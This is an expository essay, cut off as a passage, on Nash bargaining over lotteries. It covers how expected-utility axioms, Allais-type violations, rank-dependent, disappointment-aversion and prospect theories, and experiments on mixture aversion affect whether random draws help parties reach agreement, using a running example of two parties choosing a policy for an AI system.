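# Bargaining over lotteries when the parties do not maximise expected utility

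## How Nash bargaining uses expected utility and lotteries

A bargaining problem arises when two or more parties can gain by cooperating, can cooperate in more than one way, and disagree about which way is best. For example, an employer and a union may disagree over the terms of a contract, or two states over the terms of a trade agreement. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) derived a single outcome from the parties' preferences, the agreements open to them and a few general conditions. This outcome, the Nash bargaining solution, is still the standard answer to the problem. Before Nash, most economists had long held that the result depended on the parties' bargaining ability, which theory did little to explain.

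In Nash's theory, the parties can agree on either a definite outcome or a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. Nash assumed that each party values a lottery by its expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Many people do not rank lotteries this way; the classic evidence is the choice patterns that Maurice Allais described. Some also object to letting chance decide an important matter at all. How much of the theory still holds for such parties depends on where it uses the expected utility assumption.

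### The problem and a running example

Nash's idealised model assumes that the two parties are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, that each knows the other's tastes, and that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Each possible agreement is a point whose coordinates are the two parties' utilities, and these points form the feasible set. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities that the parties get if they reach no agreement. A solution is a rule that picks one feasible point for every such bargaining problem. Nash interpreted that point's coordinates as the satisfaction each party should expect from the opportunity to bargain.

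As a running example, suppose that two parties must choose a policy for an AI system that both will use. Policy A follows the first party's wishes on almost everything and gives utilities (1, 0.2), listing the first party's utility first. Policy B does the same for the second party and gives (0.2, 1). Policy C is a compromise and gives (0.5, 0.5). If the parties fail to agree, neither gets a system and the utilities are (0, 0).

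### What the utility numbers mean

These numbers are not measures of happiness. They summarise choices between lotteries, in the sense that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave to utility in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Nash's own illustration is a Mr Smith who knows that a coin toss tomorrow will bring him either a Buick or a Cadillac. Mr Smith can compare that prospect with a Buick for certain, and the theory builds utility out of such comparisons. In their usual modern form the axioms are these, for any lotteries L, M and N:

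1. Completeness: the party prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
3. Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
4. Independence: if L is better than M, then a mixture of L with N is better than a mixture of M with N in the same proportion.

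A mixture here is a lottery that draws at random between two outcomes or two lotteries. Nash used a slightly different list of five assumptions to the same effect. (His continuity assumption mistakenly has "C" where it should have "B".) One of his assumptions, which the modern axioms only imply, is that any mixture of two equally desirable prospects is just as desirable as either of them. A party with such preferences neither likes nor dislikes mixing for its own sake.

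In the running example, the first party likes A best and disagreement least, so we can set the utilities of A and disagreement at 1 and 0. By continuity, the party is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with some probability p and disagreement otherwise. The utility of B is p, which here is 0.2. Similarly, a utility of 0.5 for C means that the party is indifferent between C and an even chance of A or disagreement.

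Now take an even draw between A and B. Independence allows us to replace B inside the draw by its equivalent, a 20% chance of A. The party then gets A with probability 0.5 directly and with a further 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 by way of the replacement, which makes 0.6 in all. So the draw is exactly as good as a 60% chance of A, and its utility is 0.6. That is also the plain average of 1 and 0.2. The same argument works for any lotteries L and M and any probability p:

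u(pL + (1 − p)M) = p·u(L) + (1 − p)·u(M).

Nash called this the linearity property. The argument also involved multiplying the probabilities of the two stages and treating the result as a single lottery, which is called the reduction of compound lotteries.

The axioms fix the utility function only up to a choice of zero and unit. If u represents a party's preferences in this way, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. We therefore cannot compare one party's utilities with the other's. C gives both parties a utility of 0.5, but this does not mean that they benefit from it equally.

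### How lotteries fill in the feasible set

Suppose the parties can agree to a lottery between two agreements, with probability p for the first. Each party's utility from the lottery is the average of its utilities from the two agreements, weighted by p and 1 − p. The weights are the same for both parties, so the lottery lies on the straight line between the points for the two agreements. By varying p, the parties can reach every point on that line, and with lotteries among three or more agreements they can reach the whole area that the outermost points enclose. This area is called the convex hull; a set is convex if it contains the full line between any two of its points. Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London define the feasible set of a bargaining problem as the convex hull of the payoff pairs in a game.

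In the running example, the hull is a triangle with corners at A, B and disagreement. C lies inside it, below the edge that joins A and B.

This works only if both parties evaluate the draw linearly in its probabilities, agree on the odds, and can bind themselves to the result. Nash assumed without discussion that they can bind themselves, since he treated any mixture of available prospects as itself available. He also saw that a fair bargain might consist only of an agreement to let chance decide which party gains.

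Lotteries are not always needed to make the feasible set convex. In *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides, Osborne (2018) considers two parties who divide a good and who both have concave utility functions, so that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. The feasible set is then convex without lotteries, because splitting the difference between two divisions is at least as good for both parties as drawing one of them at random. If the parties instead choose among a few separate policies, the set may not be convex without lotteries, because someone has to design the intermediate options and these may turn out like C.

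### Four axioms and one product

Nash did not model offers and counter-offers. He asked what properties a reasonable solution should have. Textbooks now list four:

- Efficiency: the parties do not settle on a point if some other feasible point gives both of them more.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same when the parties trade places, the solution gives them equal utilities.
- Invariance: a change in the zero or unit of one party's utility changes the solution's numbers accordingly and has no other effect.
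- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the old solution, and the disagreement point stays put, the solution stays put as well.

Nash numbered only three of these four properties, and handled the fourth, invariance, by choosing convenient utility scales. Exactly one solution has all four, and it picks the feasible point that maximises the Nash product, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement utilities.

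The central step of the proof uses convexity. The utilities are first rescaled so that the point with the largest Nash product is (1, 1) and disagreement is (0, 0). No feasible point can then have u₁ + u₂ greater than 2. If some feasible point x did, the whole line from (1, 1) to x would be feasible by convexity. A small step ε along that line would change the product from 1 to 1 + ε(x₁ + x₂ − 2) plus a term in ε², which is more than 1 for small ε. This contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, and it can be enclosed in a larger set that is symmetric between the parties and has one edge on that line. In the larger set, symmetry and efficiency require the solution to be (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) is also the solution in the smaller set, and by invariance the corresponding point is the solution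 in the original utilities.

For the running example the arithmetic is as follows.

| Agreement | First party | Second party | Sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Policy B | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Compromise C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Even draw between A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.36 |

If the parties draw A with probability p, the Nash product is 0.2 + 0.64p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½. Expected-utility parties should therefore toss a fair coin between A and B. Both parties prefer this coin toss to the compromise.

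Bargainers who may use lotteries do not always agree on one. In Nash's own example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter small objects. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife, for gains of 12 to Bill and 5 to Jack. This pair of gains is a corner of the feasible set, and only this trade, made with certainty, produces it.

Even then, expected utility matters because negotiation is itself risky. Osborne describes a game in which the parties take turns making offers, and after every rejection there is a small probability α that talks break down permanently. A party considering an offer compares it with a lottery that gives its own next proposal with probability 1 − α and breakdown with probability α. In equilibrium, each party offers the other just enough to make accepting as good as this lottery. If both parties value the lottery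 by expected utility, their proposals have the same Nash product and converge on the Nash solution as α approaches zero. The result also clarifies that the disagreement point should be what the parties get if talks break down, not what one of them could get by leaving to deal with somebody else.

Of the four axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives has attracted the most criticism. In *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, de Clippel (2009) gives the usual complaint that if the options removed were all very favourable to one party, the other can fairly argue that the first party's position has weakened. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky responded in 1975 with a different solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. Both solutions choose the even draw in the running example, so the dispute does not affect what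 follows.

### What convexity is for

Besides its role in the proof, convexity is needed to show that the Nash product has only one maximum. Ozdaglar (2005), in *6.972*, lecture notes on game theory, treats existence and uniqueness separately. Existence requires only that the feasible set be closed and bounded. Uniqueness follows from convexity because, if two different points shared the highest product, the point midway between them would also be feasible and would have a higher product.

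If we remove C from the running example and forbid draws, only A, B and disagreement remain, and A and B tie. The axioms also contradict each other. The problem is symmetric, so the solution must give both parties the same utility, but only disagreement does so, and efficiency rules it out.

Convexity also justifies a common method of computing the efficient agreements. One gives the first party's utility a weight λ and the second party's a weight 1 − λ, maximises the weighted sum, and repeats this for many values of λ. When the feasible set is convex, every efficient point, including the Nash solution, maximises some weighted sum of this kind. De Clippel's version of the proof shows that the line touching the feasible set at the Nash point weights each party's utility by the inverse of its gain there, but one has to know the solution to calculate these weights.

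In the running example, the weighted-sum method selects A when λ is above ½ and B when it is below. At exactly ½, A, B and every draw between them tie, and the Nash product is needed to select the even draw. The method never selects C, because at any λ the better of A and B scores at least 0.6 and C scores 0.5. This doesn't matter for expected-utility parties, since the even draw is better than C. If both parties valued the draw at less than 0.5, C would be a better agreement than the draw, but the weighted-sum method applied to the three policies would still not select it.

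### Nash's axioms restated for lotteries

Nash's axioms concern sets of utility pairs, and quite different situations can produce the same set. de Clippel constructs five. In one, two risk-neutral people share up to four dollars in whole dollars, and two dollars each is the natural agreement. In another, one person loves risk and the other avoids it. In a third, the parties divide four apples and four bananas. With suitable utility functions, all five situations produce the same set of utility pairs, so Nash's theory must assign them all the same utility pair, although the parties' positions have little in common. It is hard to see why anyone should accept this requirement at the outset.

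The obvious remedy, stating Nash's axioms directly for lotteries over outcomes, hardly constrains the result on its own. *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (1990) proves that if any efficient lottery is chosen for each of a finite number of bargaining problems, and the choices do not directly contradict an axiom, then some continuous rule satisfies all the restated axioms and makes exactly those choices.

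De Clippel adds one requirement, that the solution should not depend on how the parties rank things that are not on offer. Together with the restated axioms and some milder conditions, this again leaves the Nash solution as the only possibility. The result is useful partly for interpreting the solution. Nash started from linear utilities, but preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are only rankings. The square of each utility would represent the same ranking, but it would bend the straight lines that lotteries produce. De Clippel starts from the parties' rankings alone and derives the use of linear utilities from the axioms.

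The proof starts with what de Clippel calls elementary problems, which have three possible outcomes: the first party gets a prize x and the second nothing, the second gets a prize y and the first nothing, or neither gets anything. Each party either gets its prize or gets nothing, and an expected-utility party can rank lotteries over two outcomes only by the chance of the better one. The axioms therefore require an even draw between the two prizes, whatever their size and whatever the parties' attitudes to risk. Any other problem can be reduced to an elementary one by adding two imaginary outcomes at the ends of the touching line through the Nash point, where one party takes everything. An even draw between those ends is worth as much to each party as the Nash point, and independence of irrelevant alternatives allows the imaginary outcomes to be deleted. In the running example the ends are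 (1.2, 0) and (0, 1.2), and the midpoint is (0.6, 0.6).

The economist John Roemer objected to this kind of result with a case where the first party can win a silver dollar and the second a Rolls-Royce. An even draw looks wrong to him, and he expects the parties to agree on a much larger chance for the dollar. De Clippel answers that he would let the other person have the car, but out of altruism, whereas the model assumes that the parties care only about their own share. That is a fair defence, but it limits the theorem to people who are self-interested in this way. De Clippel also acknowledges some experimental evidence for Roemer's view in cases where the prizes differ less.

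Another condition, which bears more directly on lotteries, requires that if both parties are indifferent between the chosen lottery and some other feasible agreement, that agreement is also a solution. De Clippel concedes that parties might reject this because they think lotteries should be avoided wherever possible. He notes that a rule which takes a definite outcome whenever the Nash solution includes one satisfies all the other axioms, but he sets this possibility aside. Such a rule would not avoid the lottery in the running example anyway, because no single policy gives (0.6, 0.6), and parties who wanted to avoid the coin toss would have to give up some utility. A later paper, *On the redundancy of the implicit welfarist axiom in bargaining theory* (de Clippel, 2015), extends the result to a larger class of preferences that includes some forms of non-expected utility.

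### Risk aversion is compatible with expected utility

The parties need not enjoy gambling. The axioms determine how utility responds to probability, but not how it responds to money or to anything else a party cares about. For example, if a party's utility is the square root of the dollars it receives, an even chance of $100 or nothing has expected utility 5, the same as $25 for certain. This party would therefore accept $30 in place of a gamble that pays $50 on average. Its risk aversion comes entirely from the concave shape of the utility function. Ozdaglar similarly models greater risk aversion by applying an increasing concave function to a party's original utility.

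In the running example, the utilities already reflect any such caution, so a party that maximises expected utility can still prefer a safe compromise to a lottery. Suppose that both parties were much more risk-averse, so that each valued its less favoured policy at 0.35 and C at 0.8. The even draw would then be worth 0.675 to each, and both would prefer C. The Nash solution would be C, with a product of 0.64, and every axiom would still hold.

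A party can violate the axioms while confirming all the original comparisons. The first party could still find B exactly as good as a 20% chance of A, and C exactly as good as a 50% chance of A, with disagreement otherwise in both cases, but prefer C to an even draw between A and B. Under the axioms, the draw is equivalent to a 60% chance of A and must be better than C, so no utility function, however concave, can represent this party's preferences by expected utility. If the second party also prefers C to the draw, the utilities of A, B and C are all as before, but the draw no longer gives the parties (0.6, 0.6).

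## How preferences over lotteries depart from expected utility

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two choices between lotteries. Many people choose in a way that violates the independence axiom, so expected utility cannot explain their choices. These choices don't show whether people like or dislike mixtures of lotteries, which a party offered a random draw between two agreements needs to know. Several theories can explain Allais's pattern, but they differ on whether people like mixtures.

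### Allais's two choices

In the first choice, option S gives 100 million francs for certain. Option R gives 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. In the second choice, S′ gives 100 million with probability 0.11 and R′ gives 500 million with probability 0.10, and both otherwise give nothing. Many people choose S over R but R′ over S′.

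We can set the utility of 500 million at 1 and of nothing at 0, and write v for the utility of 100 million. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers S to R must have v > 0.10 + 0.89v, which means 0.11v > 0.10. But preferring R′ to S′ requires 0.10 > 0.11v, so no value of v is consistent with both preferences.

The conflict comes from independence. Let H be a lottery that gives 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. The four options are then mixtures:

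- S is 11% of "100 million for certain" and 89% of "100 million for certain".
- R is 11% of H and 89% of "100 million for certain".
- S′ is 11% of "100 million for certain" and 89% of "nothing".
- R′ is 11% of H and 89% of "nothing".

In each choice, the two options therefore differ only in whether they give 100 million or H with probability 11%, and the remaining 89% is the same for both. Under independence, this common part should make no difference, but for many people it does. The pattern is consistent with the other three axioms.

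The effect also appears with smaller prizes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version with sums of around 2,400 Israeli pounds (*Prospect Theory*, 1979). In the first choice 82% took the sure amount, and in the second 83% took the slightly smaller chance of the slightly larger prize.

### The probability triangle

Economists usually draw such choices in a triangle, a diagram that HET Website's *The Early Debates* traces to Jacob Marschak in 1950. The triangle shows all lotteries over three fixed outcomes. In the version used here, the horizontal axis gives the probability of the worst outcome, the vertical axis gives the probability of the best, and the middle outcome has the remaining probability. Each corner represents getting one outcome for certain.

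In Allais's example S is at (0, 0), R at (0.01, 0.10), S′ at (0.89, 0) and R′ at (0.90, 0.10). The lines from S to R and from S′ to R′ have the same length and a slope of 10, so the four points form a parallelogram. Under expected utility, indifference curves, which join lotteries that a party finds equally good, are parallel straight lines with slope v/(1 − v), and a steeper slope means more aversion to risk. Choosing S over R requires a slope above 10, and choosing R′ over S′ requires a slope below 10. A party who makes both choices must therefore have steeper curves near S than near S′, a pattern that EconPort (2006) describes as fanning out.

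A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between their points. To find a party's attitude to mixtures, we can take two lotteries on the same indifference curve and look at the line that joins them. Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991), in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*, give the formal versions of these definitions:

- A mixture-neutral party finds every mixture of the two exactly as good as either. The indifference curve is the straight line itself. This condition is also known as betweenness.
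- A mixture-averse party never finds a mixture better than the two lotteries, and in the strict case always finds it worse. The curve bows towards the better lotteries, so the line runs through worse ones. The technical term is quasi-convex.
- A mixture-loving party never finds a mixture worse than the two lotteries, and in the strict case always finds it better. The curve bows the other way. The technical term is quasi-concave.

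Straight indifference curves that fan out are enough to produce Allais's pattern of choices, so someone can show that pattern and still be mixture-neutral. Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2014), in *The Two Faces of Independence*, show that independence is equivalent to betweenness and homotheticity together.

### Rank-dependent utility

The most popular alternative to expected utility is rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982. A party ranks the outcomes from best (x₁) to worst (xₙ) and applies a weighting function w, which rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, to the probability of doing at least that well. The value of a lottery is

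V = Σ [w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)] · u(xᵢ).

With two outcomes, the value of a lottery reduces to w(p) times the utility of the better outcome plus 1 − w(p) times the utility of the worse, where p is the probability of the better outcome. If w(p) = p, the theory is expected utility. If w is convex, as with w(p) = p², the party is a pessimist who gives the better outcome less weight than its probability.

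Such a pessimist can make Allais's choices. Suppose that w(p) = p² and that 100 million francs has utility 0.5. Then S is worth 0.5, and R is worth 0.01 + (0.9801 − 0.01) × 0.5 = 0.495. In the second choice, S′ is worth 0.0121 × 0.5, or about 0.006, and R′ is worth 0.01.

If a rank-dependent party finds policy C exactly as good as an even chance of policy A or disagreement, the utility of C is w(0.5), not 0.5. Wakker (1994) describes a way to measure utility differences that does not depend on the party's attitude to probabilities. From here on, 1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0 are the first party's utilities for A, B, C and disagreement, as such a method would measure them.

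A test for mixture aversion starts with two lotteries that the party values equally. With w(p) = p², C for certain is worth 0.5, and so is a 70.7% chance of A with disagreement otherwise, since 0.707² = 0.5. An even draw between these two gives A with probability 0.354, C with probability 0.5 and disagreement with probability 0.146. Its value is 0.125 + (0.729 − 0.125) × 0.5 = 0.43, so the party prefers either lottery to the draw and is mixture-averse. With the concave function w(p) = √p, C is worth the same as a 25% chance of A, and an even draw between them is worth 0.57, so that party is mixture-loving.

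Wang and Wu (2024), in *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions*, prove that these examples are typical. If w is continuous, a rank-dependent party is mixture-averse exactly when w is convex, whatever its utility function. The only exceptions have jumps in w and describe a party who looks only at the worst possible result and one fixed point in the distribution, such as the median.

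Risk aversion in the strong sense means disliking any change that spreads out a lottery's results without changing their average. Under rank-dependent utility, this requires both a convex w and a concave u, so a risk-averse party is always mixture-averse. A mixture-averse party may not be risk-averse, because even with a convex w, its u may make it like some spreads. Chew and colleagues state that the two properties are equivalent, which is correct when u is concave.

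### Yaari's dual theory

Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987 is the special case in which utility equals money. All of a party's risk aversion then comes from w. With w(p) = p², an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 0.25 × 100 = $25. An expected-utility party whose utility is the square root of money also values this lottery at $25.

The two parties differ once we add $1,000 to both results. The dual-theory party values an even chance of $1,100 or $1,000 at $1,025, still $25 below the average of $1,050. The square-root party values it at about $1,049, because $100 matters little to someone who is sure of $1,000.

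The dual-theory party is indifferent between $25 for certain and an even chance of $100, but values an even draw between them at 0.0625 × 100 + (0.5625 − 0.0625) × 25 = $18.75. Wang and Wu show that, when w is continuous, strong risk aversion and mixture aversion are the same property in this theory.

### Gul's disappointment aversion

Risk aversion does not always bring mixture aversion with it. In a theory that Faruk Gul published in 1991, a party compares each possible result with the value of the lottery as a whole, and results below that value disappoint it. Disappointments count 1 + b times as much as equally large pleasant surprises. The value V of a lottery is the number at which the two sides balance:

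Σ p(u − V), over results better than V, = (1 + b) · Σ p(V − u), over results worse than V.

For a lottery between two outcomes with utilities 1 and 0, this gives V = w(p) = p / (1 + (1 − p)b). When b is positive, w is convex, as it is for a rank-dependent pessimist.

The theories differ once there are three outcomes. Suppose b = 1. Then C for certain is as good as a two-thirds chance of A, since (2/3)/(4/3) = 0.5. An even draw between these two options gives A with probability 1/3, C with probability 1/2 and disagreement with probability 1/6. If V is 0.5, the pleasant surprises add up to 1/3 × 0.5 and the disappointments to 2 × 1/6 × 0.5. These are equal, so the draw is also worth 0.5.

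This result holds generally, so a party with Gul's preferences is mixture-neutral for any value of b. Such a party can also make Allais's choices, and with b = 1 it does so whenever the utility of 100 million francs is between about 0.83 and 0.90. Its indifference curves are straight but not parallel.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) combined rank-dependent weights with a reference point, usually the status quo. People judge results as gains or losses from that point. The value function is concave for gains, convex for losses and steeper for losses. The weights for gains start from the best result and those for losses from the worst, with a separate weighting function for each:

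V = Σ (weight × value) over gains + Σ (weight × value) over losses.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value of a gain x as x^0.88 and the value of a loss x as −2.25 × |x|^0.88. For an even chance of winning or losing $100, their weighting functions weight the gain by 0.42 and the loss by 0.45. The total is 0.42 × 57.5 − 0.45 × 129.5, or about −35, so a person with these preferences turns the bet down.

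For gains, the weighting function is w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61. It turns a 5% chance into a weight of 0.13 and a 95% chance into a weight of 0.79. The typical participant accordingly valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at only $78. Attitudes to risk reversed for losses, where a 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance was as bad as a sure loss of $84.

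People tend to avoid risk when gains are fairly likely and to seek it when gains are unlikely, and the reverse is true for losses. Lauzier, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes*, treat this pattern as the prevailing finding in the empirical literature. The pattern explains why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

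Because w is concave at low probabilities and convex at higher ones, the same party can be mixture-loving when choosing between long shots and mixture-averse when choosing between more secure prospects. If disagreement is the reference point, A, B and C are all gains. C for certain and a 65% chance of A are then about equally good, at 0.50, and an even draw between them is worth less, at 0.48. A 20% chance of C and a 4.9% chance of A are also equally good, at about 0.130, but an even draw between those is worth more, at about 0.149.

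### Preferring a compromise to a draw

The theories also give different values to the even draw between A and B in the running example. For the first party, the draw is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × w(0.5), compared with 0.5 for the compromise C.

| Theory | w(0.5) | Even draw between A and B | Attitude to mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.50 | 0.60 | Neutral |
| Rank-dependent utility, w(p) = p² | 0.25 | 0.40 | Averse |
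| Disappointment aversion, b = 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 | Neutral |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 0.42 | 0.54 | Depends on the probabilities |

Both the rank-dependent party and the disappointment-averse party prefer C to the draw, although only one is mixture-averse. A party that chooses a compromise over a coin toss may therefore be pessimistic about probabilities without being mixture-averse. Mixture aversion is a narrower property with its own effect on the set of feasible agreements.

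All of these theories require preferences to satisfy dominance, the principle that replacing a possible result with a better one never makes a lottery worse. This rules out a party who is indifferent between C and an even chance of A or disagreement, but prefers C to an even chance of A or B. The second lottery differs from the first only in giving B instead of disagreement, and B is better. These preferences need another explanation, such as a dislike of settling the matter by chance.

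### Can a risk-averse party like mixtures?

Chew and colleagues argue that attitudes to risk and to mixing are conceptually separate and that a good theory should not tie them together. In one of their examples, the value of a lottery is the product of two ordinary expected utilities. Suppose these are the expected amount of money and the expected square root of that amount. Then $4 for certain is worth 4 × 2 = 8. A 35.4% chance of $16 is worth 5.66 × 1.41, which is also 8. The party is risk-averse because it would accept $1.66 less on average in exchange for certainty. But it also likes mixtures, since an even draw between these two options is worth 4.83 × 1.71, or about 8.24, which is more than either option alone. A different formula in the same family combines risk aversion with mixture aversion.

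They wanted this freedom partly because an equilibrium in game theory may require players to choose their strategies at random, which a strictly mixture-averse player will not want to do.

A result Jerry Green published in 1987 also suggests that a rational party should not like mixtures. He showed that someone can lead a mixture-loving party, through a series of choices it accepts, to a lottery that is clearly worse than the one it started with. Chew and colleagues reply that the party may be accepting this loss in exchange for the enjoyment of gambling, and that the loss is limited in their theory. This reply works for a person at a casino but is less persuasive for a party to a serious negotiation, which is not supposed to gamble for enjoyment.

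### Parties who must plan before the draw

A party can satisfy all the axioms of expected utility and still act as if it disliked mixtures. Machina (1984), in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*, studied lotteries whose results a party learns only after it has had to make other decisions.

Suppose the first party must prepare for either A or B before the draw, perhaps by training its staff, and loses 0.2 if it prepares for the wrong policy. If it prepares for the right one, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.2, as before. With an even draw, preparing for A gives an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and preparing for B gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The draw is now worth only 0.5, no better than C. If the party could prepare after seeing the result, the draw would be worth 0.6 again.

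The same reasoning applies to any lottery. For each plan, the party's expected utility is linear in the probabilities. The party chooses the best plan, so the value of the lottery is the maximum of linear functions, which is convex. When two lotteries are mixed, the party must choose one plan for both, and this cannot do better on average than choosing a separate plan for each. The mixture is therefore never better than the better of the two lotteries.

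This party is not irrational, and its aversion to mixtures does not come from how it perceives probabilities. We expect this aversion to be common among organisations, which usually have to commit money and people in advance. It should also be weaker when the draw takes place immediately.

### Experiments on mixtures

In experiments, people violate mixture neutrality in both directions. Chew and colleagues cite a 1976 study by Clyde Coombs and Lily Huang in which 45% of choices violated it. Of these violations, 59% were mixture-loving and 41% were mixture-averse.

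They also reprint results from a 1986 experiment by Soo Hong Chew and William Waller, with 56 observations, which suggest that the direction depends on what is at stake:

| Worst, middle and best outcomes | Mixture-averse answers | Mixture-loving answers |
|---|---|---|
| −100, −40, 0 | 21% | 11% |
| −40, 0, 60 | 11% | 21% |
| 0, 40, 100 | 0% | 32% |
| −5,000, 0, 15,000 | 11% | 5% |
| 0, 10,000, 20,000 | 3% | 22% |
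| 10,000, 27,000, 30,000 | 4% | 19% |

People tended to like mixtures when they could only gain and to dislike them when losses were prominent. The sample was small, and violations were no more frequent overall than random answers would have produced, so only their direction looks systematic.

Camerer and Ho (1994) found widespread violations of betweenness and ruled out intransitive choices as the cause. The violations were less systematic when they presented a mixture as a draw between two lotteries than when they presented it as a single lottery with the probabilities already multiplied, so participants evidently did not treat the two descriptions as equivalent. This significantly qualifies the finding for bargaining, where a coin toss between two agreements naturally comes in compound form. But Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective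 Probabilities*, found that participants treated the two forms alike when each made a single choice and then played it. The usual practice of asking many questions and paying for one of them may therefore be partly responsible for the difference.

Camerer and Ho also fitted Gul's theory and two forms of probability weighting to data from nine studies. Each has one more parameter than expected utility and fitted the data much better. This is good evidence against expected utility but weaker evidence about attitudes to mixtures, because Gul's theory is mixture-neutral.

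### Insurance that might not pay

Some of the clearest evidence of aversion comes from insurance. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 students to imagine that they were undecided whether to insure some property at the going premium, and offered them a "probabilistic" policy at half that premium. If damage occurred, there was an even chance that the owner would pay the other half and receive full cover. Otherwise, the insurer would return the premium and pay nothing. Eighty per cent of the students refused the policy.

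A risk-averse owner who maximises expected utility should accept the probabilistic policy. If there is damage, the policy gives the same chances as a coin toss between full insurance and no insurance. If there is no damage, the coin toss costs either the full premium or nothing, while the policy costs half the premium for certain. A risk-averse owner therefore prefers the policy to the coin toss, and under expected utility the coin toss is as good as full insurance. An owner who refuses the policy must think the coin toss worse than either full insurance or none, which is mixture aversion. The weak point of this argument is the assumption that owners prefer paying half the premium for certain to an even chance of paying all or nothing, because many people take risks to avoid losses.

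Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) returned to the question with a simpler policy. They asked 86 Stanford students to imagine a house worth $125,000 with a 1 in 200 chance of fire each year. The median student would pay $700 for full cover. The alternative policy was the same except for a 1% chance that a fire claim would go unpaid. On plausible assumptions about utility, expected utility implies a discount of about 1%, or $7. In their surveys, people typically wanted more than 20% off. Wakker and colleagues explain this by the extra weight people give to small probabilities, so the large discount may not reflect any attitude to mixing itself.

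### The uncertainty effect

Uri Gneezy, John List and George Wu reported a much stronger aversion in *The Uncertainty Effect* (2006). People were willing to pay about $26 on average for a $50 gift certificate, but only about $16 for a lottery that gave either a $50 or a $100 certificate with equal probability. They valued the lottery below its worst outcome, which violates dominance, and none of the theories above can account for this.

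The finding is disputed. In 2009 Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen argued that it came from participants who had misunderstood the lottery. Uri Simonsohn replicated the finding that year and concluded that most participants had understood the instructions, and that the few who misunderstood them did not account for the result. The average prices came from separate groups, each of which saw only one offer. A bargaining party would normally see the draw and the definite agreements side by side, which should make such a mistake harder.

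### Deliberate randomisation

Many people seem to choose mixtures when they can. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney 2026) reviews a series of experiments on this. In 2017 Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same question several times. When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of participants gave different answers at least once. When the repetitions came directly one after another, 71% still did, which forgetfulness or a change of mind is less likely to explain. Someone who switches between two lotteries across repetitions in effect creates a mixture of them.

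Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) gave the same people both repeated choices and tasks in which they could build a mixture directly. Over 94% showed some preference for mixing, and those who mixed more in one kind of task tended to mix more in the other. A follow-up with two sums of money weakens this as evidence that people are mixture-loving. More than 70% of the mixtures gave some chance of the smaller sum, which nobody who prefers more money should choose, however much they like mixtures.

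Adeney designed an experiment to separate a real liking for mixtures from noisy choice and from uncertainty about one's own preferences. He recruited 900 people online in 2025 and excluded 224 of them, mostly for failing comprehension questions. Participants first combined two lotteries, using either a slider or ten repeated choices. They then chose between one of the original lotteries and the mixture they had made. Someone who made the mixture because it was the best option should put all, or nearly all, of the weight on it. Someone who leaned towards one lottery but chose noisily should lean the same way again.

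In the basic slider version, about half of the first answers were real mixtures. Only 15% of the follow-up answers to these were consistent with a preference for mixtures, below the 18% that random answering would produce. About 76% were consistent with noisy choice. People could also skip a question and accept a lottery that the computer chose, as someone with no clear preference might, but they did so 9% of the time.

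The 76% overstates the case for noise, because random answers would have fitted that explanation 60% to 69% of the time. When Adeney told participants in another version that their own mixtures would reappear, the share that fitted a liking for mixtures rose to 24%, so some people may not have recognised their mixtures in the basic version. Even so, most people who randomise in experiments probably do not want a lottery for its own sake, and we should not assume that they would welcome one in a negotiation.

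Experiments in which people build their own mixtures also cannot detect mixture aversion directly, because a mixture-averse participant puts all the weight on one lottery and an expected-utility participant normally does the same. Adeney did find an indirect sign of it. Participants gave a lottery about 3 percentage points less weight for each additional possible result, after allowing for its average and variance. He suggests that this may partly reflect mixture aversion, since a mixture has at least as many possible results as either of the lotteries in it.

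## Bargaining when mixing no longer makes the feasible set convex

Suppose both parties in the running example are pessimists with the weighting function w(p) = p². Their utilities for the three policies stay the same, but draws between policies are now worth less to them. A draw that gives policy A with probability p and policy B otherwise is worth 0.2 + 0.8p² to the first party and 0.2 + 0.8(1 − p)² to the second.

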